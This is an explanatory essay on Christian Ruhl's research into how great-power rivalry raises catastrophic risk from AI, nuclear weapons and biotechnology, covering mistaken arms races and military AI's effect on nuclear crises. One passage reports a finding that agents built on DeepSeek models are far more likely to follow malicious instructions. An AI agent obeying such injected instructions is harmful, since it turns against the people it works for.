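# Christian Ruhl on great-power conflict and catastrophic risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology

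## Why Ruhl treats great-power rivalry as a common cause of catastrophic risks

Christian Ruhl is a researcher and grantmaker who studies global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that would severely harm humanity worldwide. Much of his work concerns great powers, which are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them. Here, these are mainly the United States, China and Russia. He argues that rivalry among them raises the danger from all three of AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. If he is right, easing the rivalry, or at least the most harmful parts of it, could lower several risks at once.

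Ruhl came to the subject from history and international politics. He took two master's degrees at Cambridge, with dissertations on early modern submarines and Cold War nuclear strategy, and then managed a research programme on technology and global order at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank. In November 2021 he joined Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, first as a researcher and later leading its work on global catastrophic risks and managing its fund for them. He set out his argument about great powers in writings from those years. In June 2025 he left for another funder, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its *Christian Ruhl* page lists him as associate program officer for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

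### The idea of a risk factor

A risk factor is a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. The term is familiar from medicine, and others applied it to great powers before Ruhl did. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk at a London conference on effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), Brian Tse (2018) compared conflict between great powers to tobacco. Smoking kills people in many ways besides lung cancer, and Tse argued that conflict could likewise lead to human extinction in many ways. The obvious one is a nuclear war that chills the climate and starves the survivors. A less obvious one is that developers of advanced AI might sacrifice safety research under wartime pressure, because wars speed up technology, partly through public money, and make governments more willing to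 take risks to get a technology first.

On Tse's account, technology is a source of rivalry as well as a product of it. He extended the comparison with smoking to make this point: a new technology can lead to more conflict, just as a cut in tobacco tax leads to more smoking. One of his examples was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. China and India are close neighbours, and if either acted alone, it would change the other's weather.

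The tobacco comparison explains the idea better than it supports it. Epidemiologists can compare millions of smokers with millions of people who never smoked, but nobody can compare the twentieth century with a version of it that had no Cold War. The argument that great-power rivalry causes catastrophic risk therefore depends on mechanisms and a handful of historical cases. Still, the idea caught on. The philosopher Toby Ord singled out great-power conflict as a major risk factor in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and Stephen Clare, a researcher at Founders Pledge who later became Ruhl's co-author, wrote a long report centered on the idea.

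### Competition without war

Great-power conflict includes both great-power war, which is direct armed conflict between great powers, and great-power competition, which is rivalry short of war. In *Risks from great power competition*, another talk to effective altruists, Dani Nedal lists allies, markets, wealth, values and status among the things that states compete over.

The Cold War shows that great-power rivalry can be dangerous even without a direct war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, as Clare writes in *Great power conflict*, a profile for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. False alarms and military accidents happened regularly, and leaders were more likely to mistake them for attacks when relations were bad. Clare asks readers to imagine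 a "tension metre" that measures hostility between great powers. He thinks anyone who learned that the reading would be high for the next few decades would worry more about those decades, even with a guarantee that there would be no war.

The two dangers can also move in opposite directions. Some researchers credit nuclear deterrence with part of the long peace since 1945, because the weapons make war too dangerous to start. But they also make any war that does start far more destructive, and they can go off by accident or go missing in peacetime. Clare accepts that new technology may have made war both rarer and deadlier, with an unclear effect on the total risk. A policy that prevents war therefore does not always calm competition, so a donor who cares about both needs to consider its effect on each.

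### Clare's estimates

Clare published his first full treatment in November 2021, the month Ruhl arrived, as Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*. In it he estimated the chance of a major war in the next hundred years, by which he meant one on the scale of the Second World War or larger. He combined three models:

- The first extends the modern record of roughly two major wars per century.
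- In the second, a war of some size begins about every two years, and its death toll relative to population comes from a Pareto distribution, a curve on which most values are small and a few are enormous. Most wars then kill relatively few people, but the worst kill many thousands of times more than the average.
- The third assumes that the underlying risk of war fell considerably after 1945.

Clare weighted each model by how well he thought the arguments and data supported it, and arrived at about one in three. The weights are his own judgement, so the figure is an informed opinion, though he shows how he reached it.

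Clare's later profile for 80,000 Hours, written after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, also contains a one-in-three estimate, but this one is for a great-power war of any size and runs only to 2050. The profile includes a calculation based on the average over the past five hundred years, which is two great-power wars per century, or about 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in eighty years is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. Over thirty years, the same formula gives about 45%. Clare's estimate is somewhat lower because he treats the long peace as some evidence that the world has changed. He also notes that at the historical rate, eighty years without such a war would still have had a 20% chance of happening by luck.

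In 2021 Clare traced five pathways by which such a war, or the tension before it, could lead to existential catastrophe, by which he meant extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or a complete end to growth and progress. The pathways were a failure to cooperate against some other danger, a technological disaster, nuclear war, totalitarian "lock-in" (a repressive order that becomes permanent), and a war followed by further disasters.

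Great-power rivalry can lead to catastrophe in three broad ways. Tension alone can cause one if governments stop cooperating or rush to release a dangerous technology. War can cause one directly. War can also leave humanity too weak to withstand a later disaster, such as a pandemic.

Some recent evidence supports the first route. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan. That same year, according to reports that Clare cites, the Russian delegation held up efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. Both cases show that quarrels between great powers spill over into unrelated problems, but it is harder to establish how much riskier the world became as a result.

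Clare tried to rank the pathways by estimating the probability of each step in each chain. He found that most of the risk came from pathways that involve emerging technologies, such as advanced AI, or a breakdown of cooperation. He called these conclusions tentative, and the inputs were again his own estimates. But if they are even roughly right, a donor who thinks only about preventing a third world war is missing much of the problem, because tension can increase these risks in peacetime too. Ruhl then joined Clare to study competition over technology directly.

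### Competition over technology as a "root driver"

Founders Pledge released Ruhl and Clare's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* on 31 January 2024, co-publishing it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Ruhl and Clare set out to test a claim from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios in which great powers are in a hot or cold war, which then leads to a catastrophe involving new technology.

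Ruhl and Clare call great-power competition a "root driver" of catastrophic risk. It lies further back in the chain of causes than the individual dangers that AI safety research or better protective equipment for pandemics address. Competition pushes governments to race for military superiority, makes them paranoid about their rivals' intentions and leads them to build secretive bureaucracies. Ruhl and Clare argue that each of these effects may raise existential risk. They also argue from history that strategic competition has sped up the development and deployment of transformative technologies, and has sometimes caused it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ruhl said that features of the international system could pull states towards treating AI as a race, and so towards "premature deployment of unsafe technology".

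Ruhl and Clare sort seven effects of competition into three groups: a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents, and the spread of dangerous technologies into more hands.

Competition over a technology can raise the risk of war, as an episode that Clare describes elsewhere shows. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane set out for the Arctic to collect data on Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars, and the pilot lost his way and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons went up to protect him. He corrected his course before they met, but the effort to monitor a rival's weapons had nearly caused a clash that neither government had chosen.

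The Soviet germ weapons programme is an example of the second group, accidents. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades in search of a military advantage. It never used them in combat, but agents escaped from its research facilities and killed dozens of people. By Clare's account, they also threatened to cause a pandemic. Secrecy probably made this worse, because a government that is breaking a treaty can hardly let outsiders check its safety procedures.

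In 2018, Tse had already cited India's development of a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. He used this case of proliferation to show that countries take greater risks with technology under the pressure of conflict. It also shows how a dispute between two states can permanently add another nuclear arsenal to the world.

All three examples involve weapons that governments built for themselves, unlike AI. Tse remarked that states had mostly driven the development of nuclear and biological weapons, whereas private firms would play a significant part in AI. Founders Pledge made a similar point in *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, a 2024 article that draws on the Ruhl and Clare report. It said that technology companies were already racing one another and that a race between countries could add to this. If so, better relations between Washington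 and Beijing would remove one reason to rush, but commercial competition would remain. This limits how much of the danger from AI one can trace to great-power rivalry, though it doesn't refute the root-driver claim.

### How sure are they?

Ruhl and Clare acknowledge a lot of uncertainty about the size of the effects and, for some of them, about whether competition raises or lowers the risk. Overall, they judge that more intense competition seems likely to raise catastrophic risk through most of the pathways, and that the effects look quite important in expectation (averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood).

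Competition could make the world safer in some ways by encouraging investment in defence. A state that fears attack will invest in protection as well as weapons, and some of that protection could limit the harm from accidents or make wars less destructive. Founders Pledge considered this objection in its 2024 article but concluded on balance, citing long-term trends and the views of experts, that competition was more likely to make future wars more severe and to increase accidents and proliferation. The article's claim about war concerns severity rather than likelihood, while the 2024 report refers to the risk of war. Clare has also suggested that a divided world may be more resilient in some ways. Governments that distrust one another are less likely to adopt identical policies, so a bad pandemic policy, for example, is less likely to fail everywhere at once.

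These doubts matter more for a common cause of many risks than they would for a single risk. Reducing rivalry is appealing because it could lower many risks at once, but any risk that rivalry happens to reduce must be subtracted from the total benefit. Ruhl's approach therefore depends on rivalry doing considerably more harm than good, and on someone being able to do something about it. Ruhl and Clare are also cautious about the second condition. They call tractability their biggest concern, since states have strong incentives to compete and people within those states have incentives to encourage them.

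Ruhl has used several terms for relationships of this kind, not always for the same thing. In *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022), he described international stability as a "pathway" that shapes a number of the biggest risks. In his *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* (2022), he used "threat multipliers" for the weapons and the software. Great-power conflict is one of the dangers they multiply, so the causation runs from technology to war, the reverse of the direction he and Clare stressed two years later. The two claims are compatible, and together they describe a loop much like the one in Tse's talk.

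"Risk factor" is mostly Clare's term for great-power conflict. Ruhl used a version of it for nuclear war in September 2023, in an "ask me anything" thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that nuclear war was a major catastrophe for people alive today and also a "potential existential risk factor". He gave his reasons as questions. He asked whether Russia would start to think differently about mass-casualty bioweapons as it used up its nuclear arsenal in a long great-power war. He also asked where the bottlenecks in the supply of AI computing power would move after a limited nuclear war in the Indo-Pacific, and how such a war would affect the values, leadership and international cooperation that came after it. He offered no probabilities, but the questions show that he sees the risks as connected because a war fought with one technology could change who builds the next one, and how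 carefully.

Founders Pledge has since adopted a stronger claim than any of these. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, which Ruhl no longer leads, treats cooperation between great powers as a precondition for getting through the arrival of transformative technology safely. This implies that the world cannot get through it safely without cooperation, whereas a risk factor only changes the odds. Ruhl and Clare do not go that far in their report, where they express doubts about the size and direction of the effects.

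## Mistaken arms races, from the atomic bomb to AI

In July 2022, eighteen months before his report with Clare, Ruhl published a short article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with Haydn Belfield, who studied existential risk at Cambridge. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* is about states that race against a rival that isn't racing.

The article grew out of a disagreement over Belfield's forum essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022), which told the same history. Ruhl replied in the comments that he saw some hindsight bias in it, and the two then decided to write together, as Ruhl explained in his post introducing the article. The two historical cases come from Belfield's essay. The theory of arms races and the point that software is hard to verify appear in Ruhl's comments.

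### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. By 1939 he feared that Hitler would get a bomb before anyone else, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. That August he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and it became the Manhattan Project.

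Germany never made a comparable effort, and Hitler decided against one in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms production needed the materials and workers. Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious wartime programme either.

The American sprint took 0.4% of gross domestic product in 1944, which Belfield and Ruhl point out could have gone to other war production. It also produced nuclear weapons sooner. Belfield thinks they came perhaps a decade early, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the expense. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the war, helped by secrets its spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. Belfield wonders whether international control would have stood a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's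 death in 1953. His estimate of a decade is a guess and probably too high, since the Cold War would soon have given both sides a motive to build the bomb.

Ruhl's objection was about what people could have known in 1942, when it was possible that a murderous totalitarian regime would get the bomb first and permanently dominate Europe or a larger area. He argued that leaders facing that much uncertainty should weigh the possible outcomes rather than default to scepticism, and that the scientists and the government had made the right decision. Belfield agreed, and had said much the same in his essay. Their joint article also accepts that the scientists were right to lead the sprint in 1942. The dates support Ruhl too. Roosevelt gave his approval eight months before Hitler made his decision, so no spy could have reported that decision in time to prevent the sprint from starting.

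The stronger criticism is that the project didn't stop. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign. According to Daniel Ellsberg, whose memoir *The Doomsday Machine* is one of Belfield's main sources, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him from telling his colleagues why he had left.

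### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on the same type of rocket. American experts feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most US bombers on the ground. The United States would then be unable to retaliate, so Moscow could attack or simply threaten to. Late that year the US Air Force projected 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the CIA projected 100, according to Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a think tank where nearly everyone was working on the problem. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect.

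By the end of 1960, the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs. The United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

Belfield and Ruhl take their figures from Ellsberg, who wrote that a 1961 National Intelligence Estimate (a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies) found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. But a declassified 1961 memo published by the US State Department shows that the standing estimate for mid-1961 was 50 to 100 launchers, which officials had come to think was too high. The revision that September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25, though the head of Air Force intelligence dissented, putting it at about 50. Ellsberg was probably wrong about what the estimate contained, but four does seem to have been the true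 number of Soviet missiles. The space historian Dwayne Day gives it as established fact in *Of myths and missiles*.

The same 1961 estimate put the Soviet Union's medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe, so the threat to America's allies was real. The analysts thought the ICBM force was small because the Soviets had chosen to deploy few of a cumbersome first model while developing a better one, and they forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. They saw a delay, whereas Ellsberg had concluded that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had deliberately given up the chance of a first strike, which undermined the belief that he sought world conquest. The claim that the Soviets were not racing is therefore too strong, although on either view the United States did not need a crash programme to deter a Soviet first strike in those years.

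Belfield and Ruhl argue that this sprint brought forward today's danger that a president told of incoming missiles would have just minutes to choose a response. Belfield estimates that ICBMs arrived in quantity about five years early.

The error lasted partly because several parties gained from it. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. High estimates helped the Air Force win money and Democrats attack a Republican president. Thielmann explains that analysts also made an honest mistake. Until January 1960 they reported how many missiles the Soviets could build, and readers took this for how many they would build. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap even after the director of the CIA briefed him in July 1960. Day is fairly forgiving of Kennedy, since satellites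 did not settle the question until late 1961.

Belfield noted in his reply to Ruhl that accurate information arrived in 1944 and again in 1961 but did not stop either weapons programme. Once a government has hired people and built factories, many of those people have reasons to continue.

### When arming makes a state less safe

Belfield and Ruhl call a build-up that poorly matches the threats a state faces "suboptimal arming", a term from the political scientist Charles Glaser. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Glaser asked whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If it is, the state should arm, even at some risk of provoking a war, because its other options are worse. If it isn't, the build-up reduces the state's own security and needlessly raises the risk of war.

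The usual explanation for why arming can backfire is the security dilemma. No higher authority protects states, so each looks after itself. When one state buys submarines, the example that prompted Saideman's *Why I Don't Study Arms Races*, its neighbours can't be sure what the submarines are for, so they buy weapons of their own. The first state may end up less safe than before. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, adds that the right policy depends on what the rival wants. Deterrence is the standard answer to a greedy state, but it may make a state that is merely afraid more fearful.

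Belfield and Ruhl acknowledge that a race can be mistaken without being suboptimal. The Manhattan Project of 1942 rested on a mistaken belief about Germany but was a sensible response to what the US government knew. The American missile build-up after 1961 looks much more like suboptimal arming, because by then the government had better information. It also fits the security dilemma better, because the Soviet Union watched the American missile force grow and began building up its own a few years later, whereas Germany could hardly react to a secret bomb.

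Belfield gives the Soviet germ weapons programme as another example. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention. But President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. People died in accidents at the Soviet facilities. If Belfield is right that this belief was part of the motive, Moscow had built those facilities partly to match a programme that no longer existed.

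None of this shows how common the mistake is. American analysts also made the opposite mistake, for example when they expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. When a reader objected that such cases had no effect on the essay's conclusions, Belfield agreed that he had not established a general pattern. He had wanted to write a memorable cautionary tale. Ruhl thought it would be especially interesting to know whether misperception was the more common error, and Belfield knew of no study that had settled the question.

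### Why AI invites the same error

Satellites can photograph missile launch sites, but Belfield and Ruhl argue that software is harder to verify. They cite Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who points out that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev's bluff would be easier to repeat with a staged AI demonstration.

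In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl thought some of the warnings in Washington about an "AI gap" with China were similarly mistaken. The United States and its allies dominated high-impact research, talent and the supply chain for advanced chips. More than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay after graduating, and did. Belfield and Ruhl concluded that American experts should be neither complacent nor panicked. They also called the Chinese Communist Party and Russia real threats and asked for more intelligence gathering.

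The lead now looks smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) studies models whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each one, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

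Other measures give a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private, which suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have better models that they haven't released.

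A rival between three and ten months behind is much closer than one with four missiles against forty. Anyone who claims that China is ahead is still repeating the error of 1957, but the fear that it could catch up is no longer easy to dismiss. Raschka measures results, however, while the 2022 article measured chips, research and talent. The American advantage in chips may well persist, and Ahmed's forecast partly depends on it.

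Open weights also weaken the argument that capabilities can be faked. Any American laboratory can download Kimi and test it, which Washington could not do with Khrushchev's missiles. It is still hard to verify what each side keeps private and what each government intends to do.

### Is there a race?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that the industry exaggerated the AI race with China. Companies have invoked China to win defence contracts and to fight regulation, including a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most valuable tasks. One official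 later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy, called AI+, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy.

Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, sees a serious and growing threat. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and argues that no company in China can refuse when the party asks for its help. He writes that Chinese models can already contribute to cyberattacks, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models are twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. He and Transformer even read the same document differently. China's latest five-year plan puts AI at the top of its list of frontier technologies, which Remler takes as a sign of priority. Transformer notes that the plan promises only to "explore" paths to general AI. (Coefficient Giving,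 Ruhl's present employer, is Transformer's main funder and also supported Remler's report.)

Remler disagrees with Belfield and Ruhl less than it seems. He also dislikes talk of a race, because it breeds complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if an American one is better. He mostly recommends faster testing, public warnings and shared intelligence among allies, which is close to what Belfield and Ruhl asked for in 2022. Someone can accept every threat on Remler's list and still think that a rush to AGI would be a poor response.

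The American companies are certainly moving fast. In 2022 Belfield imagined a national project costing about $84 billion a year, which would match the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. A Brookings researcher quoted in Transformer says that American firms are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI.

### False races and the root-driver claim

Ruhl later called great-power competition a root driver of catastrophic risk. This is compatible with the warning that races are often imaginary, because governments respond to the competition they believe they face. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to deploy a powerful system has the same reason to skip safety tests as one that is right. The false race may even be worse, since it brings the danger without any gain in security.

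*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Ruhl's former employer Perry World House, includes similar arguments from several contributors. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Miles Brundage thinks that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow with the technology. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. Brundage would reject that remedy because he sees speed itself as the problem.

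The two claims imply different policies. Better information can end an imagined race, at least if it arrives before the programme has built up its own supporters, but it may do little to stop a real one. With perfect knowledge of Chinese AI today, Washington might learn that Beijing has no crash programme for AGI. It might also learn that the best Chinese laboratory is closer than it thought, and speed up its own work in response.

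Belfield argued that nobody should back a sprint unless they are highly confident that the rival has begun one. He suggested watching for top researchers who stop publishing, government money and large concentrations of computing power. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, as it would need to for a state-led push for AGI on the American model. On that evidence, China has capable companies close behind the leaders, but its government has not begun a Manhattan Project for AGI.

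## Military AI and nuclear war, and how each could worsen the other

Armed forces are putting AI into weapons, sensors and planning, whether or not anyone is racing to build AGI. In May 2022, two months before his article with Belfield, Ruhl published a report for donors on where this might lead. He worried that military AI would make war between great powers more likely, and that such a war could turn nuclear. His reasons included faster decisions, people's tendency to trust machines too much, accidents in complex systems, and military competition that erodes safety. These risks worried him more than the humanitarian objections that campaigners had mostly raised to "killer robots", or autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack people without a human decision.

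### From two weeks to two hours

If AI saves a little time on every ship and in every headquarters, the whole war speeds up. Western writers call the extreme case "hyperwar", and some Chinese writers call it "battlefield singularity". Talking to 80,000 Hours, Ruhl drew on an article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz to imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting two hours instead of two weeks.

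Many of the most dangerous options that American leaders considered during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis came up in the first frantic days, and they had time to drop them, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A president with two hours would have had to choose from that early list. Ruhl's example is Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine who blocked his captain from firing a nuclear torpedo after American ships dropped non-lethal depth charges. His case supports a slightly different point. He could stop the launch because the captain needed his agreement, however fast or slow the wider crisis was.

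In Ruhl's scenario, conventional fighting could move too fast for the leaders who have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even if AI is kept out of the nuclear arsenal. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the addition of AI to nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk. AI Frontiers disagrees, arguing that no leader will hand over the most important decision of their life to AI. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

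Hyperwar may be a long way off. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades for the tempo of war to reach or exceed human limits.

### Misplaced trust, accidents and haste

Leaders who keep the launch decision can still rely too heavily on a computer's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, Ruhl (2023) illustrates the danger with RYaN, a Soviet programme from the 1980s. It was meant to calculate the risk of a Western surprise attack from indicators such as the amount of blood in Western blood banks. A modern version would use machine learning, but nobody has launched a surprise nuclear attack, so it would have no examples to learn from and could easily give false warnings.

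Automation bias can shape the judgement of political leaders and the officers who brief them, so it could influence a leader's decision even if, as AI Frontiers argues, leaders would never blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. An undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, reports experimental evidence of the bias in both people and language models. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests that the bias will become less likely as knowledge of AI systems grows. It also argues that states will use AI less dangerously if they are confident of their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

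Accidents are harder to foresee when many automated systems interact, especially when the systems belong to rivals. No country will show an enemy what its military AI can do, so, as AI Frontiers points out, rival systems will probably first interact in a live confrontation.

Competition gives both sides a reason to field AI systems early. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to deploy thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to compete with China. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up military AI, which CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* counts among the reasons for pessimism about limits on autonomous weapons. These are signs of haste, but they don't establish that either military has lowered its safety standards, though it would be surprising if haste had no such effect.

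### Could AI give leaders more time?

In his 2023 guide, Ruhl concedes that well-managed AI in nuclear command systems might improve threat assessment, reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide. A missile's flight time stays the same, so if better sensors and software expose a false alarm in one minute rather than ten, leaders gain nine minutes to think.

AI Frontiers is more pessimistic, because AI also helps the attacker. It says that boost-glide hypersonic weapons use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, and so get much closer before anyone detects them. It estimates that they cut decision time from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Ruhl was dismissive of the "hypersonic arms race" in 2023, but his argument was about missile defence and does not address the loss of warning time. He argued that American homeland defences are not designed to stop a Russian or Chinese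 attack anyway, so a missile that can evade them changes little.

AI could lengthen or shorten a nuclear crisis, depending on whether detection improves faster than evasion and on what governments choose to buy. Ruhl's 2022 report is best read as a warning about one possible outcome.

### Confidence-building measures instead of a ban

Ruhl advised donors to fund confidence-building measures, limited arrangements that reduce misunderstanding between rivals, rather than work towards the treaty banning autonomous weapons that many campaigners want. He thought a ban was unlikely to succeed. Confidence-building measures already had a record of regulating technologies that armed forces find useful. He also thought donors should concentrate on the few states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them, rather than try to include every state.

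A ban would also be hard to verify, because remotely piloted and autonomous drones differ only in their software. Many piloted drones will probably have some autonomy as a backup for when the enemy jams their communications.

The record since 2022 supports Ruhl's doubts. A United Nations expert group has a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, so a single state can block it. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states were still debating which weapons to prohibit and which only to restrict. In October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a treaty banning autonomous weapons before 2031.

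Ruhl's alternative has been developed more on paper than in practice. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to work out what the measures might contain. Ruhl attended the resulting workshop in 2023 and described it in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Participants simulated a crisis set in 2030, with Chinese and American autonomous systems crowded around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Each group imagined how events would unfold with a different set of measures already in place. One proposal was a public promise that armed autonomous systems would "shoot second", firing only if fired on. Others would keep such systems out of certain areas or require them to signal how autonomous they were.

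The CNAS draft also notes that a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China on encounters at sea defines military vessels in a way that seems to leave out uncrewed ones. Fixing this definition appeals largely because it is a much smaller task than agreeing on a ban. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years. CNAS (2024) then published its proposals, but China would still have to be willing to adopt them.

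Donors may not have to commit to one approach permanently. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes policymakers who see political declarations and other non-binding steps as groundwork for legally binding rules later. That is consistent with Ruhl's advice, which was about where the next dollar would do the most good.

### How the forecasts have fared

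Matt Lerner, head of research at Founders Pledge, revisited the report in the organization's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026). He concluded that autonomous weapons had come closer, and that "slaughterbots" were now regularly used on Ukraine's battlefields. He also cited a new US Autonomous Warfare Command and Israel's use of AI in Gaza to find and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before.

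Other sources support only part of this. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, published by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs in May 2026, reported that it was still unclear whether fully autonomous weapons had killed anyone in battle. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected no G20 country to field such weapons until about 2031. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. If a pilot steers a drone towards a trench and the drone then locks onto a soldier by itself, some people would call it a slaughterbot and others a guided missile.

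The 2022 report cited two numerical forecasts that Lerner could check:

- Metaculus had considered whether an autonomous weapon would carry out an assassination by 2025. None did.
- Anthony Aguirre had estimated that AI could bring the cost of killing one person in war below $400. Lerner puts the figure for Ukrainian drones at about $1,000, though he doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones.

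The second figure matters for how much harm drones alone could do. In a chapter written soon after Ruhl's report, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. They thought drone swarms were unlikely to kill that many people soon, because existing weapons of mass destruction could do so more cheaply. But at $1,000 a death, a million deaths would cost a billion dollars, which a large state could afford, so cost is a weaker barrier than it seemed. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke still judged the combination of AI and nuclear weapons far more dangerous than drone swarms, as Ruhl did.

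Lerner also suggests that the report's prediction of dangerously fast decisions may have come true in the American war with Iran. AI Frontiers confirms the fast pace, with US forces striking more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But it describes AI being used to find, hit and re-check conventional targets, and reports no link between AI and the decision to go to war. Though the fighting did get faster, Ruhl's main claim, that this makes war between great powers more likely, remains untested because neither Iran nor Ukraine is a great power.

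### Three nuclear powers

Ruhl thinks military AI is arriving at a bad time, because China is joining the United States and Russia as a third large nuclear power. He compares the situation to a duel between two outlaws when a third walks up and neither knows whom the newcomer will aim at. Having three parties makes both negotiation and deterrence harder. The nuclear-risk scholar James Scouras explains the problem for deterrence in his review of Ruhl's guide: a force large enough to deter either rival alone may be too small to deter both from attacking together. If the United States builds more warheads for that reason, Russia and China may do the same.

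In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ruhl put China's arsenal at about 220 warheads in 2020 and 500 by the time he spoke, with projections of up to 1,000 by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. In June 2026, AI Frontiers put it at about 600, compared with 3,700 for the United States. China has therefore added roughly 60 warheads a year since 2020. At that rate it would have about 850 in 2030, a rapid expansion but short of the projected high of 1,000.

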